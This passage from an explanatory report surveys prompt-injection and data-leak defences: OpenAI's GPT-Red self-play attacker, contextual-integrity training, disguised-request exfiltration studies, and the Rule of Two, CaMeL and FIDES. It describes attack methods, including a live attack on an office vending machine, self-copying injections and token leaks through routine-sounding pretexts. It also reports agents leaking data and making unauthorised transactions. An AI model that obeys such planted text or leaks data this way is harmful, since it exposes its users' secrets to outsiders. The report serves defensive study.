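2. It picks a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of one email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the price list sent to an outside address.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, sees what happens and revises it. The software discards these trial runs when it later updates the models.
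4. Program code and language models check that the final attack follows the rules. An attack that breaks them earns nothing.
5. The software puts the attack into the email, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The software checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the manager's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models according to their rewards.

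The two rewards are not exact opposites. The attacker earns its reward if the assistant sends the price list, and the defender earns its own if the assistant ignores the injection and writes the summary. If the assistant avoids the attack by refusing to read the mail, neither model earns its reward. Rewarding the defender for every failed attack could teach it to refuse legitimate work.

The rules in step 4 enforce a threat model, a statement of what a realistic attacker can see and change. In most environments, GPT-Red can see the user's latest message and the original text of the item it will alter. It can change one tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not the user's settings files or the way a tool works. OpenAI built most of the environments from tasks it already used to train its models' abilities, including web research, mail and calendar access, and programming, so the attacks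 occur during ordinary work.

GPT-Red also learns to use its trial runs well. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made separate attempts with one that could build on the results of earlier attempts. With the same number of queries to the defender, the second attacker succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries.

Training against a single defender often made the attacker settle on a narrow set of tricks, so OpenAI trained it against many. In one early experiment, the team trained an attacker against nine fixed models, then tried the attacks that had worked on one model against the other eight. These attacks often failed, so the attacker had learned weaknesses particular to each model.

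For the full run, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and used defenders that included its most resistant models at the time. The run took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model.

### Does a stronger attacker produce a stronger defender?

Wallace and colleagues tested the central argument on IH-Challenge tasks by training a smaller GPT-5 model to defend against three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a fixed model that could also test its attacks on the defender, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and was the most resistant at the end, on tests it had not trained on.

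This is good evidence for the laboratories' view, though it comes from direct injections and a small model. The team also found that attackers from later stages of self-play were better at breaking nearly every version of the defender, including early versions, so the attacker had kept what it learned earlier and was not simply adapting to the defender's latest weakness.

### How strong the attacker became

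OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, in which human testers had tried to plant injections in the material that agents read. GPT-Red had not trained on any of these scenarios. According to the project's announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers succeeded in 13%.

Part of the difference comes from the chance to test attacks before submitting them. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could try attacks on the defender first. Outsiders can use an ordinary commercial model in the same way, so OpenAI's choice to keep GPT-Red internal protects only against GPT-Red's additional skill. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two models made similar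 progress on the easy ones, but on the harder ones GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

Outsiders usually can't watch a company's assistant respond to trial messages, but one of OpenAI's experiments suggests that this gives only partial protection. GPT-Red received a description of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real machine and achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

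Automated attackers can also find kinds of attack nobody had planned for. An early version of GPT-Red found one that exploits the role confusion Ye and colleagues measured. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's red team also found injections that copy themselves into an agent's emails, files and Slack messages, where other agents may read them. So far this has happened only in simulated environments.

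In a post about its browser agent, Anthropic wrote that human researchers "consistently outperform automated systems" at finding creative kinds of attack. The post dates from the period of Claude Opus 4.5, before GPT-Red. Its claim is compatible with OpenAI's, because OpenAI's comparison measured success in scenarios that somebody else had already designed. Wallace and colleagues note that humans may still think of scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

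### What the training did for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write attacks and included them in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for training the models just before GPT-5.6. The main difference from preference training is that the model acts in a full environment and is rewarded for the outcome, instead of learning from pairs of prepared answers.

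Direct injections from GPT-Red now succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol only 0.05% of the time, according to OpenAI. Indirect injections succeed more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on the company's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of indirect attempts and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The table gives these results as failure rates and adds figures for the smaller models. The figures for the smaller GPT-5.6 models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Cross took the figures for GPT-6 Sol and Luna from another blog's analysis of OpenAI's card, so they are less certain.

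| Model | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | no such model | 0.21% |
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.87% |
| Terra | 3.32% | not reported |
| Luna | 2.94% | 4.20% |

Astra's failure rate is about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the cheaper GPT-6 models improved much less. If the tests are comparable, Luna got worse. A company that runs its mailbox assistant on a smaller model to save money can't assume that the model resists attacks as well as Astra does.

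The Decoder objects that a rate like 3.8% still lets many attacks through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 tries against GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 against Astra. Most attackers are weaker than GPT-Red, but sending 330 emails costs very little.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, but has published less about its method. It exposes Claude to injections in simulated web pages and rewards the model for identifying them and refusing to comply. In the browser agent, classifiers outside the model also scan all untrusted content, and when they flag something, the software intervenes to change how Claude behaves.

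Anthropic measured the effects of the model and the safeguards separately, using an attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Opus 4.5. With the newest safeguards, the rates were 1.9% and 1.4%. Adding the safeguards prevented a larger share of successful attacks than switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic wrote that a rate of around 1% is still a meaningful risk.

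VentureBeat reports that in the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, single attempts succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. These rates are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5, which was tested differently. On the newer test, the rate without safeguards was 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not put on sale. Customers who rent only the model would need to add their own safeguards to get the lower rates measured with safeguards.

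### Testing a model on its own training partner

The main objection to OpenAI's results is that GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and most of the tests. A very low failure rate could mean that GPT-5.6 has learned to resist injection in general, or only to recognise the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to write. GPT-Red could adapt during a test by trying attacks on GPT-5.6 and revising them, but OpenAI had trained it only against models up to GPT-5.5. The PISmith tests of SecPO were stricter in this respect, because PISmith trained a new attacker against each defended model.

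OpenAI's earlier tests show that a model can get a near-perfect score and still be vulnerable. One older test placed known attacks in the results of connected services such as mail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August update, reports scores of 99.8% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol on that test. Yet GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model. OpenAI has since retired the test because recent models have saturated it. Astra's 99.79% on the newer test may also partly reflect a ceiling effect.

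OpenAI has three replies. The first is that GPT-5.6 also resists attacks it didn't train on. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each domain and all of agentic programming. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of attacks on these tests, and 89% in the best case. Some of the remaining failures reflect scoring errors. The training therefore carries over to stronger attacks and new settings, but the results there are far from 99.95%.

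GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 contest, although the automatic scoring wrongly counted one as a success. The attacks were fixed, so the result provides little evidence about how the model would handle attackers who adapt.

Outside testing shows real but smaller gains. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 27.0% of scenarios for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. This is a threefold improvement, compared with 18-fold on OpenAI's own test, though the comparison is rough because the two measures differ. The July comparison that Schneier discusses is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account, because it found almost no gain from GPT-5.5 (20.8%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%). It also ranked Sol as the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models, whereas OpenAI's indirect test ranked it last.

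OpenAI's own researchers found another weakness when they gave models a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, which contained instructions to do things like disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time, and Astra never did. The researchers had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% rate is not an estimate of the risk in ordinary use. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted over 96% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, yet it had a serious weakness in a setting unlike its training.

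Some informal evidence is more favourable to training. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people sent emails to a test assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison, who has long doubted that training could solve prompt injection, thinks the laboratories' efforts appear to make attacks much harder. However, the assistant's prompt explicitly told it not to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, so the result can't be attributed to training alone.

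OpenAI's third reply is that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests. This is plausible because training rewarded the model for finishing the user's task, but it doesn't address whether the model is still vulnerable to attacks that GPT-Red never writes.

It would be better to test the model with an attacker that played no part in its training. OpenAI already does this for jailbreaks. In one set of tests for Astra, half the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of the training data. The card describes no equivalent for prompt injection beyond the Gray Swan benchmark.

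A new attacker would still leave some cases untested if it worked under the same threat model. GPT-Red alters one tool response or a few files, so its training doesn't cover an outsider who spreads an injection across emails that the assistant reads in separate searches, or one who controls a tool's description. Wallace and colleagues also say that GPT-Red has had less training on images and on attacks that develop over several turns.

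Resistance can also decline from one release to the next. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, the November 2026 successor to GPT-6, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that jailbreak resistance had fallen in both new models. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the models refuse. Jailbreaks are a separate problem from injection, but GPT-Red's training includes both. The decline came two months after OpenAI had called Astra its most robust model.

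## Training models to judge what may be disclosed

A model could learn to ignore every planted instruction and still leak data. Suppose a supplier emails the sales manager to ask why a payment is late, and the manager tells the assistant to send a full explanation. The assistant searches the company's files and finds that the invoice had the wrong order number, the payments clerk is on sick leave, and the company is short of cash this month. If the reply mentions all three, the assistant has disclosed a colleague's medical information and the company's financial position to the supplier, even though it followed only its own user's instructions.

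A model needs to know who wrote an instruction to refuse planted ones, but it can recognise an improper disclosure from what a message contains and who will receive it, whoever asked for the message. A model that can judge disclosures this way would also be harder to exploit through injection. Even if a stranger's email got the assistant to search for the confidential price list, the model could still refuse to send it to an outside address.

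The second ability is harder to train because its examples are hard to label. In SecAlign's preference pairs, the software inserts the injected instruction, so the wrong answer is always known. Disclosures can't be labeled this way, because the same fact can be right to share in one message and wrong to share in another. The finance director needs the March payroll total for the budget, but a supplier could use it to judge how hard to push on price. A list of secrets would either keep the total from the director or let the assistant give it to the supplier.

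### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, contextual integrity, fits this problem well. It treats privacy as the flow of information in line with the norms of its setting. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, describe a flow by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which covers the purpose and terms of the exchange. (This Lan is not the one who led the eBay study of detectors.) The table applies these elements to the payroll figure.

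| Element | Reply to the finance director | Reply to the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The payroll manager, through the assistant | The same |
| Recipient | The finance director | The supplier's account manager |
| Subject | The company's employees | The same |
| Type of information | Payroll total for March | The same |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to prepare the budget | A commercial exchange about an invoice |
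| Proper? | Yes | No |

Changing one element can reverse the verdict. If the director wanted the figure in order to pass it to a friend at a rival company, only the transmission principle would differ from the first column, and the disclosure would be improper. A company therefore can't solve the problem with a list of approved recipients either.

The theory doesn't supply the norms, which vary between companies and change over time. Lan and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that research on language models has adopted only part of the theory, omitting, for example, how norms evolve. They argue that agents would be more trustworthy even if they followed the theory only in part.

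### Leaks in office work with no attacker

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often assistants make this kind of mistake in simulated office tasks that contain no injected instructions. Its 125 cases are divided equally among messages to superiors, subordinates, close colleagues, other parts of the organisation and outsiders. In each case, an agent searches simulated email, chat and meeting records and then writes to somebody. The records normally contain four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get, such as pay records, legal advice or a negotiator's walk-away price. A language model then judges which items the agent passed on.

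| Model | Cases with at least one improper disclosure | Necessary items passed on |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Across the nine models in the study, those that passed on more of the necessary items also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to people inside the company, and more in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates.

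GPT-5 leaked more when an ordinary user stressed that the task was important and asked for a thorough answer. When the user also listed useful sources without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled. The agent also passed on fewer of the necessary items.

The larger versions of GPT-4.1 passed on more of the necessary items but also leaked more. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often miss the sensitive details in long documents, and that larger ones follow the user's request more closely even when this breaks unstated norms. More reasoning reduced GPT-5's leaks only slightly. A prompt telling GPT-5 to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item cut the share of cases with a leak from 27.8% to 22.1%, but it also cut the share of necessary items passed on from 93.0% to 84.9%.

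Some of these leaks are open to dispute. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark's labels for 82.5% to 95.0% of items, and with the judge's decisions on what an agent had disclosed 83% to 91% of the time. The cases are synthetic, and GPT-5 has had several successors. But labelling errors can't explain the whole gap between 27.8% and zero, and prompting closed little of it.

### A reward for including and withholding

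Lan and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tried to train a model to judge what may be disclosed. They used GPT-4 to write the examples in three stages. The first stage picked a setting (such as an email), a domain (such as healthcare or work) and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. The second expanded each combination into a short scenario with a task, the types of information the task requires and the types the principle rules out sharing. The third filled in names and values and mixed the required and prohibited information together without labels. This produced 729 examples, 590 of them for training.

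The model first reasons about whether each item is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate to share, and then writes its answer. Program code scores the answer by looking for keywords:

reward = (required items present / all required items) − (restricted items present / all restricted items).

An answer in the wrong format scores −1. Suppose the finance director needs the payroll total, the headcount and the month from a file that also contains one employee's sick leave and another's bank details. The table shows the scores for four draft answers.

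| Draft | Required items | Restricted items | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the whole file | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Declines to help | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Gives the figures and mentions the sick leave | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Gives only the figures | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1 | 1.51 |

A model that shares everything and a model that refuses everything both score 0, so neither habit is rewarded. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several drafts for the same prompt. It subtracts the drafts' average reward from each draft's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation, which gives the values in the last column. The algorithm then makes drafts with positive values more likely and the others less likely, in small steps that keep the model close to its original behaviour.

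Lan and colleagues trained six open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an answer as complete if it contained every required item and no restricted one. They also tested the models on PrivacyLens, an independent benchmark of agents that use tools, which is closer to office work. The PrivacyLens figures in the table come from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, a later summary of the project. "Prompt only" means the model got the instructions to reason about each item but no training.

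| Model | Complete answers: before / after training | PrivacyLens leakage: before / prompt only / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% / 73.4% | 47.9% / 28.8% / 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% / 48.4% | 50.3% / 44.8% / 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.5% / 50.0% | 52.9% / 42.8% / 33.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1% / 62.5% | 18.2% / 21.3% / 18.5% |

For three of the four models, training on a few hundred invented examples reduced leaks in a quite different setting. Training also avoided the drop in helpfulness that prompting caused in Mistral-7B, whose average score on a scale from 0 to 3 fell from 1.78 to 1.17 with the prompt alone but was 1.84 after training. The exception, Llama-3.1-8B, leaked less than the others to begin with, partly because it often failed to do the task (its helpfulness score was 1.05). Among its helpful answers, leakage did fall, from 38.9% to 29.4%.

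These are still high rates for a company, and rebalancing the reward doesn't lower them much. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the reward weights from 4:1 in favour of required items to 4:1 in favour of restricted ones reduced leakage on PrivacyLens only from 38.5% to 32.3%.

The reward has two weaknesses that may explain part of this. Because the code looks for keywords, a draft that gives a salary as "a little over sixty thousand" may escape the penalty for the exact figure. The formula can also give a draft a higher score for adding required information even if it leaks restricted information too. If a task has two required items and four restricted ones, a draft that adds one of each gains 0.5 and loses 0.25, for a net gain of 0.25.

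*Need to Know* (2026) describes a stricter reward for a related task, in which a model rewrites a user's question before passing it to an outside model. The rewrite gets credit for including essential details only if the privacy check finds no leak. The credit is larger for the first few details, so the model gets a clear signal early in training. A length penalty discourages the model from adding every detail that might count as essential.

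### Teaching the two halves separately

A single reward for a whole answer also gives the model little information about which item it got wrong. Peng and colleagues raised the same objection in training against injection and scored each token instead. *It Takes Two* (2026), from KAIST in South Korea, does something similar for disclosure, using the Microsoft project's data.

Its method, SELFCI, first asks the model to explain why each required item belongs in the answer and why each restricted item doesn't. It then runs two further copies of the model as teachers. One copy reads the reasons for including items, and the other reads the reasons for withholding them. The model in training reads neither and learns to match both teachers' probabilities for each next token. With equal weights, this amounts to aiming for a target proportional to

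√(probability from the including teacher × probability from the withholding teacher).

Suppose the next words could begin the payroll total, an employee's sick leave or a refusal. The including teacher gives these probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and the withholding teacher gives 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Taking the geometric mean of each pair and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a target of about 0.72 for the total, 0.08 for the sick leave and 0.20 for the refusal. The total ends up highest because it is the only option to which both teachers give a high probability.

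The researchers also tried a simpler training target, the answer the model would give if the restricted items were missing from its input. SecPO, SecOPD and RAISED all use this kind of target against injection, where it works well. For disclosure, it reduced leaks but also made the model leave out much more of what the task needed. Resisting an injection only requires ignoring it, but good disclosure requires the model to choose what to include, and removing the restricted items doesn't show it which of the remaining ones to use.

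All seven small models gave complete answers more often after training with SELFCI than with the Microsoft method. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of complete answers was 23.3% without training, 43.3% with the Microsoft method and 53.4% with SELFCI. The same model's leakage on PrivacyLens fell from 46.9% to 40.0% with the Microsoft method and to 36.3% with SELFCI. After SELFCI training, the seven models' leakage on PrivacyLens ranged from 21.1% to 47.1%, and one model leaked slightly more than before training.

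The gain was larger in a test where a user's private details build up over many tasks, as they would in an assistant with a long memory. After 48 tasks, an untrained Qwen3-4B had leaked about 26% of the details at least once. The rate was about 21% with the Microsoft method and under 5% with SELFCI.

The SELFCI tests cover only the model's final answer, but an assistant can also disclose information in a tool call, for instance by putting a client's name into a web search. The researchers left adversarial instructions to future work, so SELFCI may reduce accidental disclosures without doing much against an attacker. Nobody has shown that either method works on models as large as those in commercial assistants.

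Recipients can also try to draw information out of an assistant through ordinary conversation. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, simulated conversations in which one language model held private information and another asked for it. The holders shared it with rightful recipients when they needed it, but also with others who weren't entitled to it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that contextual norms don't cover an opponent who deliberately probes for facts to use against the assistant's user, and trains agents for that case. For example, a supplier's negotiator might ask several reasonable questions whose answers together reveal the buyer's highest price.

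A company that rents its model can't retrain it in any of these ways, but it can add a check when the model answers. Microsoft's PrivacyChecker is a prompt that tells the model to list each information flow in a planned message, label it as one to allow or withhold, and then write the message. It reduced GPT-4o's leakage on PrivacyLens from 33.1% to 8.3%, and Microsoft reports that the model could still complete its tasks. In a version with live tools, agents built on OpenAI's o3 were tested with a general privacy reminder and with PrivacyChecker. Leakage was 24.3% with the reminder and 6.7% with PrivacyChecker when the agents used two tools, and 28.6% and 16.7% when they used three. Fu and colleagues found that a similar prompt helped GPT-5 much less and clearly reduced useful content, so the benefit probably depends heavily on the test.

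### Asking the user before sending

The best evidence on current commercial models comes from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested its models on computer and browser tasks in realistic workplace applications, including email, messaging, project management and sales software. Every task could be completed safely, but OpenAI designed the tasks with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions to make it easy for a careless agent to do something its user hadn't wanted. The rates below therefore overstate how often such mistakes happen in ordinary work.

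OpenAI trains Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model must get the user's approval, for example before making a purchase or sending certain messages. The policy applies by default, but OpenAI also tested the models without it.

| Share of runs | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
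| Data exfiltration, no policy | 15.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration, with policy | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised transactions, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |

Without the policy, Astra leaked data less than a third as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The policy cut Sol's rate from 14.1% to 8.8%, which was still about twice Astra's rate without the policy. Astra's own rate changed by only 0.2 points with the policy, too little to be meaningful.

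The policy removed about four fifths of Sol's errors on transactions, but only a little over a third on exfiltration. A likely reason is that a model has to notice that an action needs approval before it can ask, and it can easily tell when it is about to make a purchase. A disclosure is easier to miss, because it may be one column in a spreadsheet that the user did ask the assistant to send, or a folder that more people can open than the user realises.

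If that is right, Astra's training had already removed most of the errors that a pause would catch, and the remaining 4.5% are mostly cases where the model detected nothing unusual. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation but aren't a test of it, because OpenAI didn't report in the card how often the model asked for approval before a leak. Users may also have approved some of the leaks. For example, a manager asked to approve sending the March report to a supplier may well agree without opening it.

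With the policy in place, data exfiltration had the highest rate of the seven kinds of harm OpenAI measured for Astra. OpenAI also replayed about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Sol. The share of tasks with low-severity flags for misbehaviour was 14.80%, down from 19.67% with GPT-5.6 Sol, but flags for exfiltration rose. Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, the new models performed about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agents.

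### Requests that do not look like disclosures

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by making a leak look like ordinary work. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a fake access token and a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted address. The user then asked for a summary of a web page, which the researchers had written to make the agent leak the token. They counted an attack as a success only if the agent leaked the token after reading that page and did not leak it after reading a clean one.

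GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials of ten openly worded kinds of attack. The researchers then reworded the request to present the leak as a routine technical requirement or to make the destination look trustworthy. Two of the technical versions succeeded in all 20 of their trials. GPT-4o leaked the token 40% of the time across all eight versions, one of which kept the original plain wording.

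Small changes in wording had a large effect on the success rate. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of the two most effective versions five ways, the success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But 13 pages that they wrote from scratch around new technical pretexts failed in all 130 trials. A technical pretext is therefore not enough by itself, and the 40% average mainly reflects which wordings the researchers chose.

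The model apparently failed to recognize the disguised requests as disclosures, rather than considering the confidentiality rule and overriding it. In a repeat run, these requests succeeded 31.9% of the time with the rule and 38.1% without it, a difference within the variation between runs. When the researchers widened the rule to forbid sending the token in any form, there were no leaks in 120 trials. A version that listed specific forbidden actions without this general clause let 48.8% of the attacks through.

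GPT-4o-mini shows the difference between acting and judging most clearly. As the agent, it leaked the token in 62.5% of trials with the disguised requests. When asked only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret, it flagged all 80 disguised pages and none of the clean ones. The prompt told it what to look for, so a general detector would probably do worse. Still, when asked, the model could recognise the kind of request it often followed as the agent.

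In terms of contextual integrity, the disguise changes only the apparent purpose or the apparent recipient. The token, its owner and the real destination are the same in every version, so a model that judged the flow by who would actually receive the token would reach the same verdict each time. However, an assistant often learns the purpose of an exchange from emails and web pages that an attacker can write. A supplier's message might claim that the finance director has approved sharing payroll figures for an audit. Training a model to take context into account may therefore give the attacker more to forge, and neither the Microsoft project nor SELFCI tested for this.

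Rahman and Kim also tested a published SecAlign model, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with preference training against injection. It leaked the token in 32.5% of trials with the disguised requests, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. The training gave little or no protection here, but with 80 trials per model, the difference could easily be chance, so the result doesn't show that SecAlign made the model worse. The researchers had set the SecAlign model up correctly, since it resisted all 20 trials of a standard injection that the undefended model always obeyed. However, guarding a secret in an agent with tools goes beyond what SecAlign was trained for.

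The six models in the main tests were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Disguising the request raised the leak rate sharply for all of them except Mistral, which leaked about a quarter of the time either way. All six date from 2024 or earlier, before OpenAI began training its models against GPT-Red, so the study gives no estimate for GPT-6 Astra or other current models. The agent also took only one step, and the token had no legitimate use in the task, which makes it a simpler secret than a payroll figure. The ChatGPT product didn't leak a similar token in any of the 48 trials with the disguised pages, though Rahman and Kim couldn't tell which part of the product was responsible.

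Newer training has probably narrowed this gap without closing it, since the attacks that still beat SecPO often used a similar disguise.

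## The view that a deceived assistant must be unable to leak

Every defence described so far fails against some attacks. Those who favour restriction say that even a low failure rate is misleading, because the attacker chooses the wording and can keep trying until something works. They want limits in ordinary program code that still hold after an attacker has completely deceived the model.

David C argues for this view in the National Cyber Security Centre's December 2025 statement. A company should assume that anyone who can write text the assistant reads could use the assistant's tools directly, and ask what the worst result would be. The most important protections are "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that limit what the system can do. Detection and training make attacks harder, but David C warns buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. If a company can't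 tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

David C also warns of a parallel with SQL injection. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after companies had built databases into their websites without protecting them. Companies are now adding language models to most applications in the same way, and a similar wave of breaches may follow.

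Ordinary access control does not solve the problem because, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may open a system but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised. The simplest remedy that David C mentions comes from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a stranger's email can't open the price list, because the stranger can't. A mailbox assistant that followed the rule strictly could do very little, and the designs below all try to restore some of that ability safely.

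### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the three ingredients of a leak into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must not run on its own, so a person has to approve its actions or the company needs some other reliable check. Meta says this rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

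A developer could follow the rule by letting an email assistant read mail only from trusted senders. The assistant could instead read everyone's mail but have no access to sensitive data, which makes sense in a test environment. Or it could read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The last option best suits the sales manager, who needs both strangers' mail and the company's files.

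An agent can also change its configuration during a session. It might start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An outsider's instruction could then make the agent read private data but could not make it send that data anywhere.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends only on what the agent can do. That also makes it crude, since an assistant that has read one harmless newsletter faces the same restrictions as one that has read an attack. Information-flow control is more precise. Software labels each piece of data by origin and secrecy, then blocks any action that breaks the rules for those labels.

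### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes it as an instance of the Dual LLM pattern, Willison's 2023 proposal to separate the model that decides from the model that reads.

CaMeL's planning model sees the user's request and the available tools, and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text that the program needs to interpret. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks those records against the company's rule for that tool.

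When the sales manager asks for a summary of the day's mail, the program fetches the messages, passes them to the second model and displays the summary. The outsider's request for the price list reaches only the second model, which can't search files or send anything. The theft fails even without a rule against it, because no step in the program could carry it out, but the outsider can still corrupt the summary.

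A rule matters when the user's own task requires sending something out. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the price list to the customer who emailed today to request it. The company's rule for the mail tool allows a confidential document to go only to an address the user typed or to someone who already has permission to read it.

| Step in the program | What the interpreter records | Result |
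|---|---|---|
| Fetch the day's mail | The text came from outside senders | Allowed |
| Ask the second model for the customer's address | The address came from that mail. The outsider's text has tricked the model into returning the outsider's address | Allowed, since this only reads text |
| Open the price list | Only employees may read it | Allowed |
| Send the list to the address | The user didn't type the address, and its owner may not read the list | Refused |

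The outsider has completely fooled the model in the second step, but the list stays in the company. The interpreter would also block sending the list to the real customer, whose address came from an email too, unless the manager typed the address or approved the message.

### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one tool call at a time, as an ordinary agent does, so it does not need a complete program in advance. The software attaches two labels to each item of data. The integrity label marks the item as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it.

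When the agent combines items, the result is labeled untrusted if any item is untrusted, and only people who may read every item may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one file, and Ben, Carl and Dana may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

Code then enforces two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data had no influence on the call, and it may send data only if

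recipients ⊆ people permitted to read the data.

The second rule limits the damage an injection can do, but doesn't prevent it from influencing the agent. If a company enforced only the first rule, the agent could still send confidential data to an outsider, but only when the decision came from trusted sources, so the company could assume the user intended it. With both rules, the agent can't send an employees-only price list to an outside address, even when only the user's request influenced the decision.

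A simple version of this scheme is almost unusable, because once the planning model reads one stranger's email, everything it produces counts as untrusted and it can take no consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding data selectively. If a tool returns something with a stricter label than the conversation so far, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted fields in the same result stay visible. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or give it to an isolated model without tools and receive the answer in a new variable.

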